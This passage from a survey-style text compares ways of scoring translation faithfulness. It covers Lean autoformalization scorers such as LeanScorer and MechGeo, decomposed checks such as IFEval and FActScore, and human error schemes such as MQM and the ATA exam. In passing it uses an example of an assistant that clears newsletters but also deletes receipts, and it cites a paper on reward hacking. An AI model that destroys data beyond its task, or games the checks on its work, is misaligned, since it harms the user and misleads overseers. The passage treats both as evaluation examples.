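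On 831 pairs from competition problems, their score agreed with expert labels 70% of the time, with a *kappa* of 0.35. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement. On 416 textbook pairs, agreement was 67% and kappa was 0.30. These results are modest, and they don't settle the main question of whether a translation scored 0.6 is better than one scored 0.4. The experts gave yes/no labels, as they did in the tests of GTED, and such labels can only be used to test how well a score separates good translations from bad ones.

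### A score from probes

The *Equivalence Spectrum*, from the workshop paper by Mohammad and Sheikh, depends on what a statement implies instead of how someone wrote it. It needs no reference. It uses *probes*, which are statements whose logical relation to the source is known or predicted. A forward probe tests what follows from a candidate, and a backward probe tests what is enough to prove it. The method works roughly as follows:

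1. A program makes damaged copies of the source, for instance by dropping a premise or swapping two quantifiers.
2. An LLM writes probes that distinguish the source from each damaged copy, with a predicted result for each.
3. A model translates the probes into Lean, and the program discards those that aren't well formed.
4. Lean gets up to 30 seconds per probe to prove the implication between it and the candidate.
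5. The program compares the results with the predictions.

The score is then

score = 1 − (total weight of the probes with a wrong result) / (total weight of all probes)

Each probe's weight depends on the class of error it is meant to catch. Type errors, such as using the wrong kind of number, have weight 1.5, and the other three classes have weight 1. Mohammad and Sheikh set two cut-offs by comparing scores with expert labels. A candidate scoring 0.93 or above is accepted, one from 0.78 up to 0.93 goes to a human reviewer, and anything lower is rejected.

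The meaning of a score depends on the number of probes. The standard version uses 32 and a faster one uses about 10. With equal weights, a candidate that fails two of 32 probes scores 0.94 and still passes. A candidate that fails one of 10 scores 0.90 and goes to review.

### Two candidates at 0.94

Forward and backward probes together show whether a candidate is too weak or too strong. If it is too weak, it fails forward probes, because something that follows from the source doesn't follow from the candidate. If it is too strong, it fails backward probes, because something sufficient for the source isn't sufficient for the candidate. The score adds the two kinds of failure together, so it doesn't show which way the candidate is wrong.

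Suppose someone tests the sorting candidates with 50 equally weighted probes, 25 of each kind. Most of the forward probes concern the sequence of the prices, but three concern whether the list is as long as the input, whether any order has disappeared, and whether any order is new. The backward probes all describe correctly sorted lists. In 22 of them no prices are equal, and the other three arrange orders with equal prices by customer name, by order date or in reverse.

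The sorted-only candidate fails the three probes about contents. The stable candidate fails the three about ties, because a list that sorts ties by customer name needn't keep them in their original order. Both candidates score 1 − 3/50 = 0.94 and are accepted, though only the stable one is safe to enforce.

The obvious reply is to change the weights. If each of the three probes about contents has weight 5, the total weight is 62. The sorted-only candidate drops to 1 − 15/62 = 0.76 and fails, and the stable one rises to 0.95. So a weighted score can separate the two, but whoever sets the weights needs to know three things:

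- **The exchange rate.** A weight of 5 means that one probe about lost orders matters as much as five about ties. Logic doesn't supply this figure.
- **The use.** For code that relies on the specification, the probes about ties should have the higher weight.
- **The mix of probes.** Adding 200 probes about price order, all of which the sorted-only candidate passes, raises its score to 0.94 again, even with the new weights.

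A hospital or bank that checks thousands of similar specifications for one purpose may be able to settle all three, but a general-purpose judge of translations usually can't.

### The share of acceptable readings

Mohammad and Sheikh also define a second graded notion, *ε-faithfulness*, which measures something different. It starts from all the formal statements that competent mathematicians would accept as translations of the source, with a probability for each. A candidate F is ε-faithful if, for a statement I drawn at random from this collection,

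Pr[F ↔ I is provable] ≥ 1 − ε

This definition grades a candidate by the share of acceptable readings it matches, not by its distance from any one of them. For example, if 70% of mathematicians would formalize the exercise "8 divides n² − 1 for every odd n" for natural numbers and 30% for integers, a candidate about natural numbers should have ε = 0.3. A candidate with 16 in place of 8 matches neither reading and has ε = 1, the same as a false statement about triangles. The definition therefore doesn't distinguish a small error from an unrelated statement.

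If a candidate matches 70% of the readings, someone should ask the author which one they meant, but if it passes 70% of the probes, they should look for a mistake in the candidate.

Read literally, the definition has the same problem as provable equivalence in general, which treats 1 + 1 = 2 and Fermat's Last Theorem as equivalent because both can be proved. Lean can prove both versions of the exercise, so a candidate with either version matches every reading, and so does any true theorem about triangles. The definition needs to replace provable equivalence with a stricter relation, such as Li and colleagues' SemantEq. Probes have a similar weakness, because a probe that Lean can prove without assuming the candidate follows from every candidate.

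### Ranking candidates and directing attention

Despite these problems, scores are still useful for choosing the best of several candidates, because that depends only on their order, not on the size of the gaps between scores. Mohammad and Sheikh tested this with a translation system whose outputs were unfaithful 19.4% of the time. They had it write several candidates for each source and kept the one with the highest score. If the scores were low, they also showed the system a failed probe and let it try again. The share of unfaithful outputs fell to 10.3% with four candidates and 8.7% with eight. With ranking alone, it leveled off at about 14%, so the rest of the improvement came from the failed probes, which showed what was wrong.

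Ranking works less well when the score comes from an LLM judge's general impression. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated individual answers to chat prompts ten times each. At least one rating in five differed from the judge's most common rating for that answer. The scores were also high overall, which produced many ties.

Human experts can also use scores to decide which translations to read first. Mohammad and Sheikh recommend this use but advise against letting the score replace expert review. On 384 translations written by an LLM, their method agreed with the experts almost as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.77 versus 0.81). An LLM judge reached 0.58. Of the method's false alarms, 63% occurred because Lean hadn't finished a proof. A reviewer can recognize such a case from the list of failed probes, but has to read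 the whole translation if given only a score of 0.85.

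## Scores built from separate checks

A judge can also make a list of passed and failed checks without a theorem prover, by splitting a text into parts, giving each part a verdict and combining the verdicts. It can find omissions by splitting the source and checking whether the candidate contains each part, or find additions by splitting the candidate and checking whether the source supports each part. Benchmarks for following instructions mostly split the source, while those for factual accuracy split the generated text.

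### Requirements in an instruction

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, introduced IFEval, a set of 541 prompts. Each prompt contains one or more requirements that a short program can check, such as a minimum number of words or a ban on commas. IFEval combines the results in two ways:

- **Instruction-level accuracy** is the share of all requirements that the responses meet.
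- **Prompt-level accuracy** is the share of prompts whose response meets every requirement.

GPT-4 met 83.6% of the requirements, but it met every requirement in only 76.9% of the prompts. This gap widens as prompts contain more requirements. A model that meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all ten requirements in a prompt only 35% of the time.

Both measures have a strict and a loose version. The strict version checks the response exactly as written. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts this line in bold, the response fails because of the formatting marks. The loose version also checks the response with the formatting marks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The response passes if the original or any of the seven altered texts passes. GPT-4's prompt-level accuracy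 rose to 79.3% under the loose version. This version can also accept bad responses, because a response that is a few words over a limit may pass once the program deletes its first line. Zhou and colleagues therefore use it only alongside the strict version.

Developers still use this scheme. *Marco-Bench-MIF* (2025) applies all four measures to prompts in many languages. *DIAL* (2026), which describes a way to steer how closely a model follows instructions, reports prompt-level strict accuracy on IFEval and on IFBench, a 2025 benchmark with a broader range of requirements. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centered models, uses IFEval's measures but gives zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many of the stated requirements it meets.

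IFEval's requirements mostly concern form. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a word limit, and a short answer with the wrong name would meet that limit. For requirements about content, some benchmarks give an LLM judge a rubric written for the task, according to the overview in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026). A rubric can also give each requirement a weight wᵢ. If vᵢ is 1 when the response meets requirement i and 0 when it doesn't, then

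score = (w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the inbox example, the assistant clears out old newsletters but also deletes receipts. The rubric might require it to find every newsletter, delete the old ones, keep the recent ones and leave all other mail alone. With equal weights, the assistant scores 3/4 = 0.75 because it fails only the last check. If that check has weight 5 and the others have weight 1, the score is 3/8 ≈ 0.38. As with the Equivalence Spectrum, someone has to choose the weights.

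### Claims in a summary or an answer

*FActScore* (2023) splits the generated text instead. An LLM breaks the text into *atomic facts*, which are short statements with one piece of information each. A judge then checks each fact against a chosen source, such as Wikipedia, and the score is

(number of facts that the source supports) / (number of facts in the text)

*OpenFActScore* (2025), which reimplements the method with open models, lists three assumptions behind it: that nobody can dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact is equally important, and that the pieces of information in the source don't conflict or overlap.

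The first assumption fails for the summary "the drug eases migraine", based on a trial in adults under fifty. This summary contains one fact. One judge may call it supported because the trial found an effect, and another may call it unsupported because the trial covered only one age group. Splitting the source into facts would list the age limit separately, and the summary clearly omits that limit.

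FActScore also measures only precision, so a model can get a perfect score by writing one safe sentence. *FactReasoner* (2025) describes a measure that adds a target of K supported facts. If S facts are supported, recall is S/K, capped at 1, and *F1@K* is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. In one example, 6 of a response's 14 facts are supported, so precision is 6/14 = 0.43. With K = 7, recall is 6/7 = 0.86 and F1@K is 0.57. But this recall counts supported facts regardless of their importance, so a summary with seven supported facts about who paid for the migraine trial would get full recall even if it never mentioned the result.

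### LeanScorer

Yu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Mathesis*, apply the scheme to autoformalization. Their evaluator, LeanScorer, needs no reference. It works as follows:

1. An LLM lists the conditions and conclusions of the source.
2. A second LLM call compares each one with the Lean statement. It rates the pair a *match* (worth 1), a *minor inconsistency* (0.5) or a *major inconsistency* (0). A minor inconsistency has the same meaning in a different form. A major one is a clear mathematical difference or a missing condition.
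3. The same call looks for anything the list has missed, and its finding counts as one more part.
4. A formula combines the ratings into a score between 0 and 1.
5. The candidate passes if the score reaches a threshold, which they set at 0.6.

The formula is a *Sugeno fuzzy integral*, a method from the 1970s for combining ratings on several criteria. Put the n ratings in order from lowest to highest, r₁ ≤ … ≤ rₙ, and let Sᵢ be the group of parts from the i-th onward. Then

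score = the largest value, over all i, of min(rᵢ, μ(Sᵢ))

where μ measures how much a group counts. If the group contains a major inconsistency, μ is 0. Otherwise

μ(S) = max(0, (size of S / n) × (1 − δk))

where k is the number of minor inconsistencies in S, and δ is 0.1 if k is 0 or 1 and 0.2 if k is larger. The integral looks for the highest rating that a large enough group of parts reaches together. It works much like the h-index, which is 10 for a researcher with ten papers that each have at least ten citations, but not eleven with eleven.

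In one example in *Mathesis*, three of the four ratings are matches and one is a minor inconsistency. The group of all four gives min(0.5, 0.9) = 0.5. The group of three matches gives min(1, 0.75) = 0.75, and smaller groups give less. The score is the highest of these values, 0.75, so the candidate passes.

Yu, Zhong and colleagues tested LeanScorer on human-labeled translations of Chinese university entrance exam problems. Of the translations it accepted, 94% were faithful, and it accepted 89% of the faithful ones. An LLM judge that gave a single verdict on the whole statement accepted every faithful translation, but only 73% of the translations it accepted were faithful. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Decompose, Structure, and Repair*, repeated the comparison on translations of 156 textbook theorems, using a newer model for both methods. Of the translations LeanScorer accepted, 95.6%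 were faithful, and it accepted 89.4% of the faithful ones, compared with 86.2% and 91.7% for the single verdict. Splitting the judgment into separate checks seems to make a judge accept fewer bad translations, but also slightly fewer good ones. Other tests were less favorable. LeanScorer accepted many small meaning-changing edits in the test by Yu, Wu and colleagues, and in *Beyond Compilation* it agreed with the majority of human judges on only 45 of 59 statements.

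Researchers still use the method with its original threshold. Liu, Dong and colleagues use it to measure the faithfulness of their own system's translations, and *FormalRx* (2026) uses a reimplementation as a baseline.

### The veto and the threshold

Yu, Zhong and colleagues intend any major inconsistency to give a score of zero, as the first version of *Mathesis* (2025) states, but the formula printed in 2026 doesn't do this. Suppose the ratings are one major inconsistency and three matches. The group of all four parts counts for 0, but the group of three matches still counts for 3/4, so the score is 0.75. A single minor inconsistency gives the same score. To give a zero for any major inconsistency, a program has to check for one before it uses the formula.

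One of the LeanScorer prompts printed in the 2025 paper includes an example in which the source concludes that s < t, but the Lean statement concludes only that s ≤ t, which is weaker. The example lists this as a major inconsistency, along with two minor ones and five matches. Without a separate veto, the 2026 formula would give 5/8 = 0.625, and the weakened theorem would pass.

The threshold also makes most of the formula irrelevant to the verdict. A group that includes a minor inconsistency can contribute at most 0.5, because its lowest rating is 0.5. Only the matches can bring the score to 0.6, and they contribute their share of all the parts. With the veto, LeanScorer rejects a candidate if any part has a major inconsistency, and otherwise accepts it if at least 60% of the parts are matches. The penalties for minor inconsistencies change some scores below 0.6 but never change a verdict.

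A test in *Mathesis* fits this analysis. Yu, Zhong and colleagues varied the value given to a minor inconsistency from 0.1 to 0.9 and measured F1, the harmonic mean of the two percentages they had reported for LeanScorer. F1 was 0.92 for values up to 0.5 and fell to 0.88 from 0.6 upward, where the value is large enough to reach the threshold.

The rule can fail a faithful translation. If two of its four parts have the right meaning in a different form, only the other two count as matches, so the candidate scores 0.5 and fails.

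### MechGeo's score

Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MechGeo*, also use a threshold of 0.6, but for a much simpler score. Their system translates problems in Euclidean geometry into Lean and scores each translation by

F = 0.7J + 0.3C

J is an LLM judge's rating: 1 for consistent with the problem, 0.5 for partly consistent and 0 for inconsistent. C is coverage, the share of the points declared in the translation that the problem mentions. The system accepts a translation if F is at least 0.6, so the three ratings lead to different results:

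| Judge's rating | Score F | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.7 + 0.3C, so at least 0.7 | Always passes |
| Partly consistent | 0.35 + 0.3C | Passes if C is at least 5/6 |
| Inconsistent | 0.3C, so at most 0.3 | Always fails |

As Shen and colleagues intended, coverage affects whether a translation passes only when the judge rates it "partly consistent". Such a translation with six points passes if five of them appear in the problem (0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60) and fails if only four do (0.35 + 0.20 = 0.55).

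Coverage is a weak tiebreaker because it detects added points but not missing ones. A translation that declares only three of a problem's five points has full coverage. Coverage also doesn't measure how the points are related. Shen and colleagues note that "D lies on BC" can mean that D is anywhere on the line through B and C, on the segment between them including its ends, or strictly between them. Translations of all three meanings can declare the same points and so have the same coverage. If the judge calls a translation partly consistent because it uses the wrong meaning, the translation still scores 0.65 and passes if it has full coverage.

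The system's prover found counterexamples to 14 of the Lean statements produced for 43 geometry problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads, showing that those statements were false. Experts then corrected them, and the prover proved the corrected versions. The counterexamples thus revealed unfaithful translations that the formalizer's own scoring and repair loop had not fixed.

### Three rules for the same ratings

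The rule of combination matters even when judges agree on every part. Suppose a judge uses LeanScorer's three ratings for the sorting requirement and checks these five parts:

1. The specification covers every list.
2. The output is in ascending order.
3. No item is lost.
4. No item is added.
5. The specification requires nothing else.

A new candidate, "reworded", means the same as the exact one but expresses parts 2, 3 and 4 differently, so the judge rates each of those parts a minor inconsistency. The stable candidate gets one minor inconsistency for its extra requirement about ties, since every program that meets this candidate still sorts correctly. The next table shows the ratings combined by mean, by minimum and by LeanScorer's formula with the veto.

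| Candidate | Ratings of parts 1 to 5 | Mean | Minimum | Veto with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reworded | 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Stable | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sorted-only | 1, 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| No-duplicates | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

With a pass threshold of 0.6, the mean accepts all five candidates, including the specification that an empty list satisfies. The minimum accepts only the exact candidate, and the veto rule accepts the exact and stable ones. None of the three rules accepts only the two faithful candidates, exact and reworded.

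Moving the cut doesn't help, because no rule in the table scores the reworded candidate above the stable one. The problem is that the ratings use "minor inconsistency" for both harmless rewordings and small real differences. If the judge called the extra requirement a major inconsistency, the minimum and the veto rule would accept the two faithful candidates and no others with a cut at 0.5. The mean would still score the stable candidate at 0.8, above the reworded one.

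*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (Xu, Quan and Freitas, 2026) uses the strictest rule. Its system runs eight checks, including whether each formal statement has the same meaning as its source sentence, whether every claim in the source appears in the formal version, and whether each symbol stands for a concept in the source or the library. Other checks cover the reasoning and the code. A candidate passes only if no unit fails or stays undecided on any check. Otherwise, the system revises it and tries again.

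In a loop, adding a check to such a rule can let more errors through, because a check that wrongly rejects a correct candidate keeps the loop running, and a later, incorrect candidate may pass. Xu and colleagues proved a limit on this effect for a fixed sequence of candidates. Suppose a loop returns a correct result for 70% of problems and an incorrect one that passes every check for 10%. If a new check wrongly rejects a tenth of the correct results, the loop continues on 7% of the problems, so it could return incorrect results for at most 17%. A new check that never rejects a correct candidate can't increase the number of incorrect results.

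### Errors between the parts

A translation can be wrong even if every part of it is right. In the statement "for every list, there is a list in ascending order, and there is a list with the same items", each half matches part of the sorting requirement, but the two halves don't have to describe the same list. The empty list satisfies the first half, and the unsorted input satisfies the second.

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a similar problem with biographies. A generated paragraph about "Dick Hanley" mixes facts about different people with that name. Wikipedia supports every fact in it, so its FActScore is 100%, but a reader would wrongly think the facts all describe one man.

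The 2025 version of *Mathesis* reports that some Lean translations put the problem's conclusion among the premises and gave the theorem the conclusion "True". LeanScorer sometimes passed them because it could find all the conditions and conclusions somewhere in the code. A judge therefore has to check that each part is present and has the right role.

A part can also match in wording but differ in meaning, because a Lean term may not mean what its name suggests. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 in Lean's natural numbers. *Aria* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps LeanScorer's split but uses a program to look up the library's description of every Lean term in the candidate and give these descriptions to the judge. This can reveal errors such as arguments in the wrong order, but it doesn't address a wrong connection between two correct parts.

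### Conditions in several pieces, and additions

Checking the parts of a translation separately can also make a correct translation look wrong. A specification could express "the same items" as two conditions: every item in the input appears in the output at least as often, and the two lists have the same length. Together the conditions are equivalent to "the same items", but neither is on its own. Liu, Dong and colleagues found that LeanScorer sometimes makes this kind of mistake when one condition in English becomes several dependent hypotheses in Lean. It compares the hypotheses in isolation and reports a major inconsistency.

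Under a veto, a single wrongly reported major inconsistency is enough to reject a faithful statement. If a judge makes this mistake on 2% of correct parts, independently, it will reject about 18% of faithful statements with ten parts. If the score were the mean of the part scores instead, one such mistake would lower the score of a ten-part statement by only 0.1.

A list made from the source has no entry for anything the translation adds, so checking against it can miss additions. One exam problem in *Mathesis* gives an equation about a sequence and asks for a proof that the sequence is arithmetic, meaning that it rises or falls by the same amount at each step. A translation included everything in the problem but also assumed that the sequence was arithmetic, which left nothing to prove. According to the 2026 paper, LeanScorer marks such extra assumptions as misaligned. But the prompt printed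 in 2025 has an instruction to look for missing or implicit conditions and doesn't mention added ones. Checking in both directions, as FaithAlign's links do, is more reliable.

### How finely to cut

Scores also depend on how many parts the judge uses. In the five-part list, the stable candidate has four matches and one minor inconsistency, which gives 0.8 under LeanScorer's formula. Suppose the judge had used only two parts, "the output is the input in ascending order" and "the specification requires nothing else". The candidate would then have one match and one minor inconsistency, score 0.5 and fail. The mean would fall from 0.9 to 0.75. The minimum would still be 0.5, because splitting a matching part into smaller matching parts never changes it.

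The share of supported facts has the same weakness. A biography with two true claims and two false ones scores 0.5. If the program splits each true claim into three smaller ones and leaves the false ones whole, the score rises to 6/8 = 0.75, although the text is unchanged. Judges may agree more easily on smaller parts, but scores are comparable only if the texts are split in comparable ways. A judge comparing several translations of one source should therefore list the parts once, before seeing any translation, and use that list for all of them.

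The list can also be wrong. Liu, Dong and colleagues checked by hand how two models split 90 mathematical statements into conditions and conclusions. Gemini 3.0 Pro split 95.6% correctly, and Qwen3-Max 87.8%. They ran this check to choose a model for translation, but LeanScorer's first step is much the same task. If the model leaves a condition off the list and the later search for omissions doesn't find it, a translation that drops the condition can still get a perfect score.

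## Error types and severity in translation assessment

Few texts split into conditions as neatly as a theorem does, so people who assess translations between human languages usually read the whole text, mark each error where it occurs, and record its type and severity, meaning how much harm it does.

In 1992, the translation scholar Anthony Pym distinguished two kinds of error to compare translation classes with foreign-language classes. With a *binary* error, there is a right answer and the learner gave a wrong one, such as "she go" for "she goes". With a *non-binary* error, the alternatives to the learner's choice include acceptable ones as well as wrong ones. Pym argued that the errors specific to translation are non-binary.

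The American Translators Association has published an example from its training for exam graders. In a Spanish letter, a tax agency writes that it has detected "anomalías" in someone's "situación fiscal". The graders accept both "has detected anomalies in your fiscal situation" and "has found irregularities in your tax position". They reject "The IRS has found evidence of fraud in your tax return."

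"Non-binary" here refers to the number of right answers, not to degrees of faithfulness. A grader can pass the first two translations and fail the last one without using a scale. A theorem can also have several faithful versions in Lean. A judge can still correctly pass or fail each version, but one who accepts only the wording of a single reference treats a non-binary choice as binary.

### Faithful to what, and to whom

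Theories of translation disagree about what a good translation must preserve. In the 1960s, Eugene Nida, who worked on Bible translation, distinguished two kinds of equivalence. *Formal equivalence* keeps the form and content of the message as close to the original as possible. *Dynamic equivalence* aims to give the new readers substantially the same relation to the message that the original readers had.

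Hans Vermeer held that a translation's purpose determines how closely it should follow the source, and that one source may need different translations for different purposes. Hagemann's *Translation ‘errors’* (2020) starts from Vermeer's 1978 argument that an "error" doesn't necessarily stop a translation from serving its purpose.

Christiane Nord accepted that purpose matters but added *loyalty*, a duty to people rather than a relation between texts. The translator owes it to the source's author, the client and the readers. A translation may serve a new purpose, but it shouldn't contradict the author's intentions or mislead readers about how it relates to the original.

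Suppose a helpline wants the tax letter translated as a short note to its staff: "Caller has a tax problem and needs an accountant." Vermeer could consider the note a good translation because it does what the helpline needs. It isn't equivalent in either of Nida's senses, since it drops most of the content and its readers aren't the people in trouble. Nord could accept it if the staff know it is a summary. The version about fraud would be disloyal to the tax agency even if a client had asked for a more frightening letter.

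A judge who asks whether a candidate says exactly what the source means uses a stricter test than Vermeer's. Purpose still matters when the judge decides how serious an error is.

### A score for one sentence

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a framework for marking and weighting translation errors, which grew out of EU research projects between 2012 and 2018. Each organization chooses the error types and weights that suit its texts. The group of types closest to faithfulness is called *accuracy*. According to a definition hosted by the web standards body W3C, it concerns the relationship of the translation to the source, so a judge can't assess it by reading the translation alone. Its main types are:

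- **Addition:** the translation includes content that the source doesn't have.
- **Omission:** the translation lacks content that the source has.
- **Mistranslation:** the translation gives the source's content a different meaning.

*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) provides a widely used set of error weights. A major error carries a penalty of 5 points, a minor error 1, and a minor punctuation error 0.1. A neutral remark, which records only the annotator's taste, carries no penalty. Annotators mark at most five errors in each segment, which is usually a sentence. A segment too garbled for anyone to mark individual errors receives a penalty of 25 points.

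An annotator might mark the rejected tax sentence like this:

| Marked text | Error type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "IRS" for the Tax Administration Service | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "evidence of fraud" for "anomalies" | Mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "tax return" for "fiscal situation" | Mistranslation | Minor | 1 |

The total is 11 on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst possible). If two other annotators gave the sentence 10 and 6, its final score would be 9, the average of the three scores.

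Organizations that check whole documents also take length into account. In W3C's *MQM Terminology*, the quality score is a multiple, usually 100, of 1 minus the penalty after adjustment for length. In the simplest version,

quality score = 100 × (1 − penalty points / number of words)

The Spanish sentence has 12 words, so a penalty of 11 gives a score of about 8. In a 600-word letter with no other errors, the same penalty gives a score of about 98. With a pass mark of 95, the sentence fails and the letter passes, even though both accuse the reader of fraud.

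Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues (2024), in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement*, propose different methods for samples of different sizes. For very small samples, starting from a single sentence, they recommend statistical quality control instead of the usual scoring. This addresses the unreliability of short samples, but it doesn't help someone check a whole letter for a dangerous mistake, because an average over a long text makes any single mistake look small.

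### Where the weights come from

The MQM guide *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025) multiplies each error count by one weight for severity and another for error type. Two major errors (severity weight 5) of a type with weight 2 therefore add 2 × 5 × 2 = 20 penalty points. Comparing the score with a cut-off gives a pass/fail rating, which the guide describes as the ultimate goal of the evaluation.

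Organizations use different weights for severity. The European Parliament's *Calculation of Quality Mark* (2024) assigns 50 to a minor error, 150 to a major one and 1,500 to a critical one, meaning an error that makes the text unfit for use. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) uses 1, 5 and 10. The table converts each scheme so that a minor error has a weight of 1.

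| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | Not used |
| *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| European Parliament | 1 | 3 | 30 |

The choice of severity weights can reverse which of two translations scores better. If a minor error counts as 1 penalty point, a translation with four minor errors scores better than one with a single major error when a major error counts as 5 points, but worse when it counts as 3.

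Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major error and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings of translation systems with the ability to tell them apart. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* also compares sets of weights by how stable the rankings are. Stability is a sensible goal for ranking systems, but it isn't evidence that one major error does as much harm as five minor ones.

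The harm an error causes depends on the text and its use. Transius, a center for legal and institutional translation in Geneva, notes in its scheme that a punctuation error may be critical in a sensitive passage and have no significant effect elsewhere. Dybiec-Gajer proposes basing the concept of error on risk instead of linguistic categories. Freitag and colleagues left out the "critical" severity level because its definition often depends on context and they expected annotators to apply it subjectively.

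The stable sorting specification has the same difficulty. Its extra rule about ties is a minor error for a team that enforces the specification, but a major one for a team whose code relies on it. A severity label is therefore incomplete unless the judge also states how the specification will be used.

### The certification exam

The American Translators Association (ATA) certifies translators with a pass/fail exam in which candidates translate two passages. Graders classify each error by type and give it 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 points, which determine the result. ATA's *Framework for Standardized Error Marking* (2023) lists addition, omission and "faithfulness" among the errors of meaning. A faithfulness error is a translation that strays too far from the source's meaning. According to ATA's *Into-English Grading Standards* (2017), the points for an error of meaning depend on how much it reduces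 the translation's usefulness for the purpose stated in the exam instructions. A language error that leaves the meaning intact receives at most 4 points.

A grader can also subtract up to three points for exceptional translation. Under ATA's current *Grading Procedure*, a passage fails with 18 or more points. Two graders mark each exam, and a third marks it if they disagree.

Under these rules, a passage can pass with a 16-point error, the most serious on the scale, because it fails only at 18 points. Eighteen one-point errors are enough to fail it. In *Death by a Thousand Cuts*, Lizama reports from two graders that most candidates fail because of many one- or two-point errors, rather than long sentences or technical passages. Graders can also subtract up to three points for exceptional translation, so a passage with a 16-point error and a 4-point error passes if the grader subtracts all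 three.

Binghamton University uses the opposite rule in its translation exam, where a single error of meaning fails the candidate. Both rules can be reasonable for an exam, because it judges a translator from a sample of work. ATA describes its passing standard as "a level of obvious competence with some room for growth", and a competent translator can make one bad mistake. But someone about to send the tax letter needs to know whether that letter is faithful, so a points allowance is unsuitable.

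ATA's point total also depends on judgment at every step. *Analytical assessment of legal translation*, which applies the method to a legal text, observes that the system has a number of subjective elements, although it looks entirely objective at first because it counts errors. Graders have to decide what counts as an error and how many points it deserves. ATA notes that the exam has no separate items with right or wrong answers, which agrees with Pym's account of translation errors.

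### Expert error marking and crowd scores

For years, researchers ranked machine translation systems mostly by overall scores. In 2020, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collected ratings from 0 to 100 for each segment. Crowd workers rated Chinese-to-English translations by comparing them with a human reference, while researchers and translators rated English-to-German translations by comparing them with the source.

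Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the same material, which covered 1,418 English segments and 2,000 Chinese ones. For each language pair they took ten sets of translations, some by people and some by machines. Six professionals marked errors for each language pair, three of them on each segment. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers rated the translations from 0 to 6 without marking errors. The table shows where the human translations ranked under each method.

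| Human translation | WMT rating | Crowd, 0–6 | Professionals, 0–6 | Professionals, marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, first | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| German, second | 4th | 2nd | 2nd | 2nd |
| German, heavily paraphrased | 10th | 5th | 3rd | 3rd |
| English, first | Not rated | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| English, second | 9th | 7th | 2nd | 2nd |

Professionals who marked errors ranked every human translation above every machine translation, while WMT had ranked one human translation last in each language pair. At the time, this was strong evidence against claims that machines had matched human translators. But professionals who gave only a 0-to-6 score also ranked the human translations first, and their system rankings mostly agreed with those from marked errors. Much of the change therefore seems to have come from using professionals, not from having them mark errors. The heavily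 paraphrased German translation makes this plausible, because crowd workers seem to prefer literal translations that are easy to check, while a professional can see that an unusual wording is correct.

Marking errors showed what the systems got wrong. In the German translations, machines lost more than four times as many points as people for mistranslations, but people lost more points for additions. Human translators may add words to make a sentence flow better. An overall score doesn't show this difference, which would matter to a court that wants nothing added to a witness's statement.

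Freitag and colleagues argue that any overall score depends on noticing errors, so annotators should write them down. Others can then calculate different scores from the same annotations, based on which errors matter for their use. They can't do this with only a single score from 0 to 6.

The marks are expensive to collect, however. Freitag and colleagues estimated that a reliable ranking would take 951 ratings per system for English to German and 3,720 for Chinese to English. In 2024, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues introduced a cheaper method, *error span annotation*. Annotators highlight each error and label it minor or major, without choosing a type, and then rate the whole segment from 0 to 100. In 2025, WMT used this method for most of the human-evaluated language pairs and MQM for two.

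In the tax sentence, an error span annotation would mark "IRS" and "evidence of fraud" as major errors. This would show which words are wrong but not why. Omissions need special treatment because the translation contains no words to highlight. A tool by Gudoshnikov (2026) lets annotators mark a segment of the source together with its counterpart in the translation, much like the links between phrases in FaithAlign.

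LLM judges now use the same procedure. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes GEMBA-MQM, a method that gives a GPT model three worked examples and has it follow the steps of human MQM annotation. Explicit error marking has become more useful as translation systems have improved. *CHORUS* (2026), which presents a system for professional translators and AI agents to work together, warns that evaluations without such marking can mislead when strong systems differ only subtly.

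### Twenty-eight types of formal error

*FormalRx*, from July 2026, applies error marking to Lean statements. Its model gives a verdict, names the error type, quotes the faulty code and writes a corrected statement, but it doesn't rate severity.

The researchers reviewed about 2,000 unfaithful translations and sorted the errors into 28 categories in three groups:

- **Semantic errors** change the mathematical content, for instance by using the wrong operator.
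- **Constraint errors** change the conditions, for instance by dropping a premise.
- **Implementation errors** come from Lean computing something differently from ordinary mathematics, such as dividing whole numbers and discarding the remainder.

Two semantic categories are distinguished by the direction of the error. *Quantifier strengthening* includes replacing "there exists" with "for all", and *quantifier weakening* includes the reverse. In one example of strengthening, the original statement is that some positive whole number k makes k · 2ⁿ + 1 composite for every positive n. The translation changes "some" to "every", which makes the statement false, since k = 1 and n = 1 give the prime number 3.

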